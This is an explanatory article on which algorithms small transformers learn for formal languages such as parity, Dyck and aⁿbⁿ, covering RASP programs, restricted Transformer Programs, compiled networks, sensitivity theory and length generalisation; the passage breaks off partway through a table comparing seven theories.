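# Finding the programs that ordinary transformers learn on formal languages

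## Formal languages, transformers and the idea of a learned program

A formal language is a set of strings that follow exact rules, such as all strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. Computer scientists and linguists use formal languages as simplified models of the syntax of programming languages and human languages. Researchers also use them to study the transformer, the neural network architecture behind today's large language models. They train a small transformer on one formal language, check whether it handles new strings correctly, and then try to work out which algorithm the trained network runs. They have to work this out because no programmer wrote the algorithm. It results from training, which adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs fit the examples.

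### Four languages and the memory they need

The strings of a formal language use a finite alphabet but can be of any length. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* that a maximum length would make every language finite and remove many of the differences between kinds of language.

The first example is the language of all strings that contain the symbol s. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) study how a transformer learns this language in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*. A machine that reads the string from left to right needs one bit of memory to record whether s has appeared yet.

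Parity, the language of bit strings with an even number of 1s, also needs one bit. Picture a machine with two states, "even" and "odd", that starts in "even". Each 1 moves it to the other state, and each 0 leaves it where it is. The machine accepts the string if it finishes in "even". On 1 0 1 1 it moves to odd, stays there, returns to even and finishes in odd, so it rejects the string, which indeed has three 1s. (Some authors, Strobl and colleagues among them, define parity as an odd number of 1s. That only swaps the accepting state.)

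A machine like this, with a fixed number of states and no other memory, is a finite automaton, and the languages that finite automata recognise are the regular languages. Parity is regular but harder than "contains s", which belongs to a simpler subclass, the star-free languages, that never require counting modulo some number. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, give two examples that look almost identical. The language (ab)\*, any number of repetitions of ab, is star-free because you only need to check that the string starts with a, ends with b and never has the same symbol twice in a row. The language (aa)\*, all strings of a's of even length, is not star-free.

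The third language, aⁿbⁿ, consists of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. No finite automaton can recognise it, because two different numbers of a's must eventually leave the automaton in the same state, and it then cannot distinguish them when the b's follow. A machine with a counter can recognise the language by adding one for each a, subtracting one for each b, and accepting if the count ends at zero, while its states check that no a comes after a b.

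The Dyck language consists of correctly nested brackets. With one kind of bracket, recognizing it also takes only a counter, which tracks the current nesting depth. The depth must never fall below zero and must end at zero. With two kinds of bracket, the machine needs a stack to check that brackets close in the right order. For example, the string ([)] has the right number of each bracket but closes them in the wrong order. The stack holds the open brackets, and the machine removes the top one when its matching closing bracket arrives. Capping the nesting depth leaves only finitely many possible stacks, which makes the language regular.

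### What a transformer computes

An automaton reads one symbol at a time and updates its memory, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel, using the same number of layers however long the string is. So it is not obvious how a transformer could carry out the parity or counting procedures above.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard parts of a transformer. An embedding turns each symbol into a vector (a list of numbers) and usually adds a second vector that encodes the symbol's position. Each layer reads from these vectors and adds its own output to them. Interpretability researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream.

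A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. At every position the network multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to get a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. The output at position i is then

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ,  with  αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The better the key at position j matches the query at position i, the larger the weight αᵢⱼ. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values. In a language model, j runs only over position i itself and earlier positions. A layer usually contains several such attention "heads" side by side.

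The second part, the feedforward layer, applies the same learned function to each position's vector, without using the vectors at other positions. After the last layer, a matrix turns each vector into one score per symbol, and these scores are used to predict the next token (here, the next symbol). Researchers working with formal languages often change this last step. Some train the network to answer yes or no to whether a string belongs to the language. Bhattamishra and colleagues train it to output the set of all legal next symbols. For example, in aⁿbⁿ, either a or b can follow aa, but only b can follow aab.

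Some languages, such as "contains s", need little of this machinery. The network that Han and Ghoshdastidar analyse for this language has one attention head and ignores positions. Its output is twice the total attention weight on s, minus 1, and a positive output means yes. Suppose a string of ten symbols contains a single s. If attention is uniform, s gets a weight of 0.1 and the output is −0.8, which is wrong. If s has an attention score 7 higher than every other symbol, its weight is e⁷/(e⁷ + 9), or about 0.99, and the output is about +0.98. For a string without s, the output is −1.

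A transformer can also use averages in place of a counter. In Bhattamishra and colleagues' construction for one kind of bracket, an opening bracket has the value +1, a closing bracket has −1, and attention is uniform. The average at each position is then the current depth divided by the number of symbols so far, so it is 1/3 after "(()". A feedforward layer can check whether this ratio is positive, zero or negative, which is enough to apply the rule.

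### RASP: writing down what a transformer could do

Matrices of weights are a poor notation for algorithms. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced a better one, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. Its values are sequences with one entry per position, and *Tracr* (2023), which presents a compiler from RASP to transformer weights, describes them as the rough counterpart of the residual stream. There are three basic operations:

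- **select** compares every pair of positions and produces a grid of true and false values, which fixes the positions that each position draws on. It corresponds to the pattern of attention weights.
- **aggregate** takes such a grid and a sequence and, for each position, averages the selected entries. It corresponds to the averaging step of attention.
- **Elementwise functions** work on each position separately, like a feedforward layer.

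The following program finds the most frequent symbol in a string of a's and b's. It extends an example by Weiss and colleagues that computes the fraction of a's.

```
everywhere = select(1, 1, ==)
frac_a = aggregate(everywhere, 1 if tokens == "a" else 0)
frac_b = aggregate(everywhere, 1 if tokens == "b" else 0)
answer = "a" if frac_a > frac_b else "b"
```

On the input `a b a`, the first line compares 1 with 1 for every pair of positions, so all nine entries of the grid are true. The second line turns the string into 1, 0, 1 and averages these values, which gives 2/3 at every position. The third line averages 0, 1, 0 and gives 1/3. The last line compares the two fractions and returns `a`.

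Language models need a causal version, in which a position can select only itself and earlier positions. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses such a version and takes the last entry of the output as the prediction. The fractions of a would then be 1, 1/2 and 2/3, and the last one still gives the right answer. Later variants include C-RASP, which works with counts and true-or-false values.

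RASP idealises the network because its selections are all or nothing, while a real transformer's attention weights are graded and never exactly zero.

### Behaviour, circuit and program

A trained network may not run the program that someone has written for its task, because different algorithms can give the same output for every string. Weiss and colleagues found an example in sorting. Their RASP program finds each symbol's place in the sorted string by counting the smaller symbols, then moves the symbol there, which takes two layers. But transformers with a single layer also sorted with 99.0% average accuracy. Their attention was close to uniform, which suggests that they used a different method. The alphabet had only 100 symbols, so the network could use bucket sort, which counts how often each symbol occurs and writes out the sorted string from the counts.

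To explain how a network produces a behaviour, interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that produces it. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, argue that a circuit is not yet a program, because it usually applies only to one input length and one template. Their example is a network that copies a string in which no symbol repeats. To find the next symbol, the network must find the current symbol in the original string and take the one after it. That symbol could be at any position, so a circuit would connect the output to every position, with a different diagram for each length. A program covers all of these connections with one aggregate operation.

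Complexity theory has an older version of the same point. A Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, takes inputs of one fixed length, so recognising a language requires a separate circuit for each length. Strobl and colleagues note that if nothing ties these circuits together, they can recognise even languages that no computer program can decide, because the right answer can be built into each circuit. Separate explanations for every length may therefore fall well short of an algorithm.

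A learned program is a description of the network's computation that, like code, applies to inputs of every length. Researchers can sometimes find one. Huang and colleagues trained transformers to name the most frequent symbol and extracted essentially the program above, which they wrote in D-RASP, a dialect they designed for this purpose.

Still, a network matches its program only within limits. The program "put all the weight on s" is correct for strings of any length, but the "contains s" network, with its score advantage of 7, starts to give the wrong answer when a lone s sits among more than about 1,100 other symbols, because their small weights then add up to more than half. Anyone who says that a network has learned a program should also say how closely the two agree and over what range of lengths.

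A learner's hypothesis space is the set of all functions or programs it could end up with. For an ordinary transformer of a given size, this includes every function that some setting of its weights computes. Some researchers deliberately shrink the space. For example, the Transformer Programs in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) have a restricted architecture that makes it possible to extract readable Python code. Training can fail to find a function even when it is in the space. Strobl and colleagues list a hand-built transformer that recognises parity, but they also report that transformers in experiments failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 symbols.

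### Why a known rule helps

With a formal language, the researcher knows the correct answer for every string and the hidden state after every symbol, such as "odd" in parity or the current depth in a bracket string. The researcher can then look for that state inside the network. If a proposed algorithm involves tracking depth, for example, the researcher has an exact value to compare with. With English text, nobody can write down the one correct next word, or list what a reader has to remember to predict it.

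The researcher also chooses the distribution of the training data, and can therefore calculate how accurate a wrong rule would be. Han and Ghoshdastidar draw symbols at random from an alphabet of d symbols and end the string with probability 1/(d − 1) after each one, so that exactly half of the strings contain s. Longer strings are more likely to contain it. With an alphabet of ten symbols, a rule that ignores s and accepts only strings of seven or more symbols is right about 73% of the time, so an accuracy of 73% would not be evidence that the network had learned to detect s.

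A shortcut is a computation that gives right answers on the training distribution without following the intended step-by-step rule. For instance, a network trained on parity with strings of at most 50 bits could count the 1s and store a separate answer for each count from 0 to 50. It would make no mistakes in training, but it would have no stored answer for a string with 51 1s.

The usual test for this is length generalisation, meaning correct behaviour on strings longer than any in training. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on aⁿbⁿcⁿ (equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, in that order) with strings of up to 50 symbols. Two versions scored 100% at those lengths. The version with a vector for each absolute position fell to 62.1% on lengths 51 to 100 and to 5.3% on lengths 101 to 150, while the version without position vectors stayed at 100%. The test measures only behaviour,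 so more than one program may pass it, but passing rules out algorithms that work only on short strings.

The learned program can also change during training. Researchers track it by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the network's weights at particular moments. In some runs the network fits its training data early but begins to generalise only much later, an effect known as grokking. Researchers can compare checkpoints from before and after the test score jumps to find out whether the general algorithm appeared suddenly or was already forming before the score improved.

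## Why study ordinary transformers instead of ones built to be readable

A network's program is hard to find because nothing forces the weights into a form people can read. Researchers can restrict the hypothesis space before training so that every network that training could produce corresponds to readable code, or they can train an ordinary transformer and analyse whatever it learns.

### Transformers that convert into Python

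*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduces a restricted transformer, called a Transformer Program, whose residual stream is a list of named variables, each with its own coordinates. Every component reads a small, fixed set of these variables and adds one new variable to the list. In an ordinary transformer, many components add their outputs to the same coordinates of the residual stream, so different pieces of information overlap.

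The components have limits too. An attention head compares one query variable with one key variable and learns one key value to match each query value. Attention is hard, so the head copies from only one position, the nearest match. Another kind of head counts the matches instead. A feedforward layer reads two variables and works as a lookup table, so a researcher can write it out in full by trying every input.

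In one trained program for two kinds of bracket, ( ) and { }, a head in the first layer copies the previous symbol to each position. A lookup table takes the previous and current symbols and outputs the code 13 if they form an illegal pair, (} or {). A head in the second layer then attends to any position marked 13 and passes the code to later positions.

Gradient descent works by small adjustments, but a choice such as "read the position variable" is all or nothing. Friedman and colleagues therefore trained a probability for each option. Early in training, the network uses a blend of the options, and a "temperature" setting that falls from 3.0 to 0.01 sharpens the blend into a single choice. After training, they kept the most probable option for each choice and converted the network into Python code that computes the same function.

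This worked well on short strings. The best sorting program got 99.8% of output symbols right on strings of at most 8 symbols. For brackets, the program had to label every prefix of a 16-symbol string as complete, valid so far or invalid, and it got 99.3% of labels right with one kind of bracket and 99.1% with two. Listing a string's symbols in order of frequency went worse, at 75.7%. The Transformer Program beat a standard transformer at finding names in news articles, so the restriction does not always lower accuracy. But when Friedman and colleagues doubled the maximum length and the alphabet size of the algorithmic tasks from 8 to 16, standard transformers beat Transformer Programs on most of them, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest case.

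The main problem seems to be that training can fail to find a program the model is able to represent. In principle, a two-layer Transformer Program can reverse a string of any length by finding the position of the end marker, subtracting the current position, and copying the symbol at the resulting position. Training from random weights reached only about 24% accuracy. When Friedman and colleagues set the attention heads and the inputs of the lookup table by hand and trained the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9%. When the only part of attention they left random was the choice of variables that the second head reads, accuracy fell to between 14% and 20%.

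The code is also hard to read. The best program for one kind of bracket had 9,975 lines, or 892 after automatic pruning. In a sorting program, one head attends to a 1 from the early positions and to a 4 from most of the later ones, and raises that digit's score at those positions. This rule is easy to follow, but it is only a rule of thumb about where digits tend to end up, and a few hundred lines of such rules do not form a recognisable sorting algorithm.

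### Wrong answers behind high scores

The accuracies above count each output symbol separately. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Jonathan Lee, Narmeen Oozeer and Philip Quirke trained 2,160 Transformer Programs on nine tasks and also measured how often the whole answer was right. These are some of the results for the best program on each task:

| Task | Symbols right | Whole answers right |
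|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| One kind of bracket | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Ranking symbols by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

Even a score of 100% on whole answers did not guarantee correctness on every input, because it was measured on a random sample of test strings. Lee and colleagues used a verifier, which translates the trained network and the task definition into logical formulas and uses an automatic solver to search for an input on which the two disagree. They accepted a counterexample only if the Python program also got it wrong.

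One program was supposed to replace each symbol with the number of times it occurs in the string, and it scored perfectly on sampled strings. The solver found that it failed on seven 4s in a row, where it answered 6 at every position instead of 7. In the code, a head counted to seven correctly, but the last step could only choose among the labels 1 to 6, because no training example had a 7 in its answer. Only 6 of the 279,936 seven-symbol strings over this alphabet repeat one symbol throughout, so a random test will usually miss them.

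Lee and colleagues added strings with large counts to the training data and retrained five models. All five were then correct on all 335,922 strings of up to seven symbols. Sorting was harder to repair, and only one of about 30 retraining runs produced a model that sorted every string in the tested range. Both bracket programs also had errors. The program for two kinds of bracket labelled a string invalid and then, one symbol later, valid so far, although no later symbols can fix an illegal bracket.

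Much of the accuracy disappeared when the blended choices became discrete. At one point in training, an addition model got 90.5% of whole answers right with its choices still blended, but the Python program extracted from the same weights got only 14.2%. On another task, five models all rose above 99.8% during training, but only one finished with a perfect program, and the worst finished at 32%.

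### Compiled networks

David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a human-written RASP program into a transformer without any training. It first graphs the program's operations and determines which values each variable can take. It then turns each operation into weights for the matching part of the transformer and gives each variable its own coordinates in the residual stream. For a program that computes the fraction of x's so far, the residual stream has 14 coordinates. Twelve hold the input, one marks whether the current symbol is an x, and one holds the fraction.

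Lindner and colleagues also compiled programs for sorting and bracket checking. They wanted networks with known programs for testing interpretability tools. In several projects, including *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), researchers try to recover the RASP program from the compiled weights.

Success on compiled models is weak evidence about programs that gradient descent has found, because the compiler puts each variable in a separate place and nothing in training encourages this. Lindner and colleagues squeezed a compiled sorting network into fewer coordinates by training a single matrix while keeping all other weights fixed. The training penalised any difference from the original network's output at each layer. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8, where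 1 would mean the same direction. The original stored each symbol's target position in a set of coordinates, one for each possible position. The compressed network seems to have stored it as a single number. If training one matrix changes how a network represents its variables, training from scratch can change far more. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

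### The argument over restriction

A transformer built to be readable can learn only the programs its constraints allow, and the language models people use have no such constraints. For example, the RASP sorting program by Weiss and colleagues counts how many symbols are smaller than each symbol, so its attention must match one query value with many key values. A head in a Transformer Program can match each query value with only one key value. Friedman and colleagues tried heads without this limit, which reached similar accuracy but were harder to understand. So when a Transformer Program sorts by rules of thumb, the limit on its heads may be the reason, and the result is weak evidence of what an ordinary transformer would learn.

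One good reply from supporters of restricted architectures is that the usual tools for analysing a finished network are indirect. According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), they "rely on auxiliary approximations rather than the model's native computation". Experiments that intervene on the network only partly solve this problem. A Transformer Program avoids it because the code and the final network compute the same thing. Researchers are still developing this approach. *Weights to Code* (2026), for example, extracts programs from another restricted architecture, the Discrete Transformer.

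The other reply is that an ordinary network may not contain a short program. Huang and colleagues tried to decompile ordinary transformers trained on 17 formal languages. They succeeded on 9 of the 14 languages where the networks generalised to longer strings, and on none of the other 3. They regard failure on networks that do not generalise as a finding about those networks, but they accept that their method can also miss a short program that is there. So for the five languages where the networks generalised but decompilation failed, it is unclear whether the networks contain no short program or the method missed it.

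Supporters also argue that people can verify readable code, but the evidence for this is weaker. On one counting task, Lee and colleagues used a solver that took about 100 minutes to check all strings of six symbols and had not finished strings of seven after eight hours. They instead ran the program on all 279,936 strings of seven, which can also be done with an ordinary network, without readable code. Neither kind of check covers longer strings. A Transformer Program would not handle those anyway, because its code lists positions one by one up to a fixed maximum (for example, "position 5 attends to position 4"), and a person still has to work out the general rule.

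Lee and colleagues could use the code to explain particular errors, like the missing 7. They did not recover the whole algorithm of either frequency-ranking program they studied, each of which had more than 2,000 lines. Restricting a transformer makes sense for someone who wants a small component whose every step can be inspected, but it cannot replace studying ordinary transformers to learn what training does to them.

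### Mathematics from ordinary networks

Two groups of mathematicians have used ordinary transformers to find exact statements that they could then prove. Neither group trained a restricted model for comparison, so a Transformer Program might have led them to the same results.

Dyck paths are the strings of the Dyck language with one kind of bracket, written with 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The zeta map turns each Dyck path into a Dyck path of the same length, and no two paths into the same one. It matters in combinatorics because it connects two formulas for the q,t-Catalan numbers, a family of polynomials. Mathematicians already knew several ways to compute the map when Huang, Jackson and Lee derived a new one from a trained transformer in *From Black Box to Bijection* (2025). They added a full proof in *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic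 Interpretability* (2026).

Their network has an encoder, which processes the whole input, and a decoder, which writes the output symbol by symbol while attending to the encoder's vectors. They shrank each part to one layer with one head and trained the network on the 742,900 Dyck paths of length 26, and it still computed the map almost perfectly.

They then plotted where the decoder attended at each step. The decoder started with positions at the greatest nesting depth. It paid almost no attention to the 1s, and from a deep 0 it often moved to the next 0, one level lower. When they blocked all attention from the decoder to the 1s, accuracy fell by only 1.5%. A linear probe, which is a linear model trained to read a variable from a network's activations, recovered the depth from the encoder's vectors with 84% accuracy.

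From these clues they wrote an algorithm called the scaffolding map. It starts from the peaks, the places where a 1 comes just before a 0, and works down from the deepest level. In each round it goes from right to left through the peaks at the current depth and all positions its agents have reached, and writes down their symbols. Two agents then start from each peak, one moving right along the neighbouring 0s and the other moving left along the neighbouring 1s. Each agent moves one step per round and disappears when its run of equal symbols ends.

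For example, the path 110100 has peaks at positions 2 and 4, both at depth 2. The first round visits positions 4 and 2 and writes 11. Agents are now at positions 5, 3 and 1, so the second round writes 001. Only the agent at position 5 can continue, so the third round writes 0 for position 6. The output is 110010.

Huang, Jackson and Lee got a hint from the network that depth was important, along with a rough order of visits. They turned this into a precise procedure, extended it from one length to all lengths, and proved that it gives the zeta map, apart from a convention about reading the string backwards with 0s and 1s swapped. Their proof shows that the algorithm is correct, but not that the network runs it. The algorithm visits the 1s, which the network almost ignores, and the probe got the depth wrong about one time in six. They call the network's method a "fuzzy" version of theirs,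 and also saw signs that different training runs reach different solutions.

In *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, the other team, Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026), studied the symmetries of a plane tiled with equilateral triangles. The letters a, b and c stand for the reflections in the three sides of a chosen triangle. Every string of these letters describes a symmetry, but many strings describe the same one, because two equal letters in a row cancel out and aba gives the same symmetry as bab. The task was to predict which letters can begin, or end, a shortest string for a given symmetry. For example, the shortest strings for the symmetry aba are aba and bab, so both a and b can begin or end one.

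Grigsby and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and four heads on strings of up to 36 letters. They made it somewhat easier to analyse, for instance by fixing its bias terms at zero, but they did not restrict what its attention could do. They used only one string per symmetry, the alphabetically first of the shortest ones. Over four runs, test accuracy averaged 100% for first letters and 99.96% for last letters. Most of the first-letter test items also occurred in the training data, but in follow-up runs with more new items, the transformer still got at least 99.3% of the new ones right.

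For first letters, the last position gave 44% to 51% of its attention to the first six letters of a 36-letter string, compared with 17% if attention were uniform. This led Grigsby and colleagues to conjecture that the first six letters always determine the answer. For last letters, the network attended mainly to positions an even number of steps from the end. This suggested that the final letter is always a possible ending, and that the letter before it is also one exactly when some letter an even number of steps from the end occurs again two places later. In aba, the first a occurs again two places later, so b is also a possible ending.

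They proved both statements without the network's help. They found no reference for either statement, but think experts probably know both already. The network's results suggested where to look, but only when the data were clean. On random strings of the same three letters, test accuracy began to fall at length 5.

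## Choosing a language and predicting what can be learned

Before training a transformer on a formal language, a researcher should write down what they expect it to learn, because almost any result can seem reasonable afterwards. A transformer can fail at a language in three ways: no setting of its weights recognises the language, such a setting exists but gradient descent does not find it, or training finds a setting that works only on strings about as long as those in the training data. Theorists call the existence of suitable weights expressivity and the ability of training to find them learnability.

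Transformers can fail to learn a language that they are able to express, as happens with parity. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a parity transformer by hand that made no mistakes on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, but they could not train one. Their trained transformers also sometimes had trouble with FIRST, the language of bit strings that start with a 1, when strings were longer than those in training, even though the rule depends only on the first symbol.

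### Writing candidate programs

One way to form a prediction is to write a program for the language using only operations that a transformer has. C-RASP suits this well because it can move information between positions only by counting. Every line of a C-RASP program has a value at each position i, which is either true or false or a whole number. The central operation is

#[j ≤ i] P(j)

which returns the number of positions up to and including i where P is true. The other operations work on one position at a time. They test which symbol is there, combine truth values with "and" and "not", add or subtract counts, choose between two counts, and check whether one count is at most as large as another. The program accepts a string if its last line is true at the last position.

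Here are programs for majority (at least as many 1s as 0s) and for Dyck-1, the Dyck language with one kind of bracket.

```
# majority
ones(i)   = #[j ≤ i] symbol(j) is 1
zeros(i)  = #[j ≤ i] symbol(j) is 0
accept(i) = zeros(i) ≤ ones(i)

# Dyck-1
opens(i)  = #[j ≤ i] symbol(j) is "("
closes(i) = #[j ≤ i] symbol(j) is ")"
below(i)  = not (closes(i) ≤ opens(i))
errors(i) = #[j ≤ i] below(j)
accept(i) = errors(i) ≤ 0 and opens(i) ≤ closes(i)
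```

On the string `())(` the totals are equal, but after the third symbol there are two closing brackets and only one opening bracket. So `below` is true there, `errors` is 1 from then on, and the program rejects the string.

A transformer can run these programs with averages in place of counts, as in Bhattamishra and colleagues' construction for brackets. Majority needs one attention layer. The Dyck-1 program compares counts to find certain positions and then counts those positions, so it needs two layers. If the network only has to list the legal next symbols of valid strings, it needs only the current depth, and one layer may be enough. A researcher can test these predictions by varying the number of layers.

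The programs also suggest where a real network might fail. Yang and colleagues note that a feedforward layer computes a continuous function, so it can only approximate a yes-or-no comparison. At position i, two counts that differ by 1 give averages that differ by 1/i, and this gap shrinks as the string gets longer.

Parity has no C-RASP program, but Chiang and Cholak's hand-built transformer gives a candidate algorithm. The string has a start marker at position 0, n is its length including the marker, and k is the number of 1s.

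1. Uniform attention computes k/n.
2. At every position i, a feedforward layer compares i/n with k/n and marks the position where i = k.
3. Two attention heads look for the mark. One gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions, and the difference between them shows which kind of position holds the mark.

On 1011, k is 3, so the mark is at position 3. Because 3 is odd, the number of 1s is odd. The method works at every length, but only by a tiny margin. For even n, the final score is less than 2/n² away from zero, so at n = 100 the network gives the right answer a probability below 0.50005. The network also needs i/n as an input, and this value changes with the length of the string. According to *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026), earlier constructions for parity rely on design choices that standard gradient training cannot use.

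### Why parity is hard

Suppose a head attends uniformly to 100 bits. Flipping one bit changes the average by only 0.01 but always reverses the parity. As the number of 1s goes from 0 to 100, the correct answer for parity changes 100 times, while for majority it changes once. A network that computes parity from the average therefore needs a feedforward function that oscillates rapidly. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that such functions require larger weights and make the loss curve more sharply around the solution.

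*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves limits for both hard and ordinary attention. With hard attention, each head reads a single position. Fixing a small share of the symbols in the right way then makes the output depend on only a constant number of the rest, however long the string is. Flipping any other unfixed bit changes the parity but not the output, so no hard-attention transformer recognises parity at every length. The same argument rules out Dyck-1.

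For ordinary attention, the proof shows that changing one symbol moves the network's final vector by at most a constant divided by the string length n, where the constant depends on the weights. As strings get longer, the outputs for odd and even strings therefore become almost equal, and the network's cross-entropy, an error measure that takes confidence into account, approaches that of guessing. Accuracy can still be perfect, as the hand-built network shows. For any maximum length, some transformer is both correct and confident up to that length, but it needs more layers, more heads or larger weights as the maximum grows.

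Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed spread, can get around this limit by magnifying tiny differences. Chiang and Cholak used it to make their network as confident as they liked on inputs of any length, but only after removing a small constant that implementations add for numerical stability.

Hahn's bound cannot be the whole explanation, because it also applies to FIRST, which transformers usually learn well. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, distinguish the two with average sensitivity. For a function f on strings of n bits, this is

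asₙ(f) = the average, over all 2ⁿ strings x, of the number of bits whose flipping changes f(x)

For parity, every flip changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is n. For FIRST it is 1. For majority it grows like √n, because a flip changes the answer only when the counts of 0s and 1s are nearly tied. With 100 bits, the average sensitivity is 100 for parity and about 8 for majority.

They then proved a result about the loss landscape, which is the loss viewed as a function of the weights. It concerns the average squared change in the output of a network that outputs +1 or −1 when its weights are shifted by a small random amount. For very long strings, this average is at least asₙ(f)/n minus a term that is tiny for wide networks, however small the shift. For parity the bound is close to 1, which is the error of a network that always outputs 0. For majority and FIRST the bound goes to zero,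 so the theorem gives no reason to expect them to be hard to learn.

Weights that compute parity on long strings exist, but almost any small change to them makes the answer wrong. This would explain why training rarely finds them. It also explains why a network that handles short strings fails on longer ones, because the longer strings require it to match those weights almost exactly.

In experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, Hahn and Rofin found that the minima for parity became steadily sharper with length, while those for majority and FIRST were orders of magnitude flatter and changed little. When they trained on parity with 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero. They discarded runs that did not converge, so these results don't show how often training finds a solution. The theorem also doesn't show this, because it describes the loss landscape but not the path gradient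 descent takes through it. It applies only to encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, and only in the limit of very long strings. The theorem is consistent with the finding that transformers can learn parity when they write out the running answer after each bit, because each step then depends on only a few symbols.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) later proved a stronger result that is harder to use. On long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has many strings where flipping any single bit leaves its output unchanged. Parity has no such strings, so the paper concludes that transformers can't learn it on long enough inputs. The same argument applies to FIRST, because flipping the first bit always changes the answer. Yet transformers do learn FIRST at the lengths researchers normally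 use, so the result may not help much in predicting what they learn from 50-symbol inputs.

### Do short programs predict length generalisation?

Sensitivity can warn that a language will be hard, but low sensitivity does not guarantee success. Hattie Zhou and colleagues made a positive prediction in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, the RASP-generalisation conjecture. It states that a transformer trained until it does nearly perfectly on its training distribution is likely to generalise to longer strings under three conditions:

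- One transformer can represent the correct rule for all lengths.
- A simple program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, expresses that rule.
- The training data are diverse enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them but fails elsewhere.

The condition on data is easy to break by accident. Suppose every incorrect string in a Dyck-1 training set has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A program that only compares the two totals would then fit all the data, and it is shorter than the correct program. The conjecture therefore gives no reason to expect the network to learn the correct one.

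In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a model learned to count from one number to another. It was trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers and counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100. Zhou and colleagues present the conjecture as a way to predict behaviour, and do not claim that the trained weights resemble a compiled program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues later provided some evidence on that stronger claim by recovering short programs from several generalising networks. The conjecture was hard to refute because nobody had fully formalised RASP-L, so a researcher who failed to find a program for a task could not prove that none existed.

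*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a theorem about an idealised learner. For each n, the learner considers transformers that accept inputs of up to n symbols. It keeps those that match the target on every string of length up to n/2, and picks one whose complexity is almost as low as possible. The complexity measure adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and a penalty for position-dependent attention. By the theorem, if the target has a C-RASP program, then beyond some value of n the chosen transformer is correct on all strings of length up to n.

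The proof works by elimination. If a simple solution exists for all lengths, the complexity of the chosen transformers stays bounded, so there are only finitely many underlying algorithms to consider. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some length. Once training has covered strings up to the longest of these lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

A real training run satisfies few of these assumptions. The network trains on a sample of strings, may not fit them perfectly, and learns by gradient descent, which does not search for the least complex solution. The theorem also assumes that the network treats a string the same way wherever it starts in the context, and it covers only networks with learned position vectors or none. It does not specify how long the training strings must be, so a researcher who trains on strings of 50 symbols cannot tell from it whether 50 is enough.

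The theorem's version of C-RASP adds operations for networks with position vectors. These operations can test whether a position is odd or even, for example, and count only positions at a fixed distance, such as the previous one. With them, Huang, Yang and colleagues found programs for 13 of the 17 regular languages that Bhattamishra and colleagues had assembled, and proved that the other four have none. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The networks generalised on the languages with a program and failed on those without one. This is strong support, although they chose the training settings using performance on lengths up to 100, so strings longer than the training ones had some influence on the setup. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same split across random seeds, with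 training strings of up to 200 symbols and test strings of up to 500.

The languages that C-RASP can express do not follow the order of the classical hierarchy. C-RASP has a program for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which no finite automaton can recognise, but none for the language of strings over a, b and e in which the last symbol other than e is a b, which a two-state automaton can recognise. The counts of a's and b's do not show which came last.

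### Seven theories and 19 tasks

C-RASP and sensitivity are two of several theories of what transformers can do, and these theories often make conflicting predictions. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) worked out what seven of them predict for 19 tasks, supplying new proofs where the literature had gaps. They then trained transformers to test the predictions.

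The experiments on learning at the training length used a four-layer causal transformer, inputs of size 8 to 256, and training sets of 256 to 65,536 examples, with five random seeds for each combination. A task counted as easy if at least one run reached 90% accuracy, adjusted for guessing, at size 256. The experiments on length generalisation trained models on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, using all 27 combinations of three model sizes and nine position encodings. Other experiments tested pretrained language models.

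The table gives the predictions for three of the tasks and the number of tasks whose results each theory predicted correctly. The sensitivity theory applies to fewer tasks than the others.

| Theory | How it models a transformer | Majority | Parity | Dyck-1, any depth | Right at training length | Right on longer strings |
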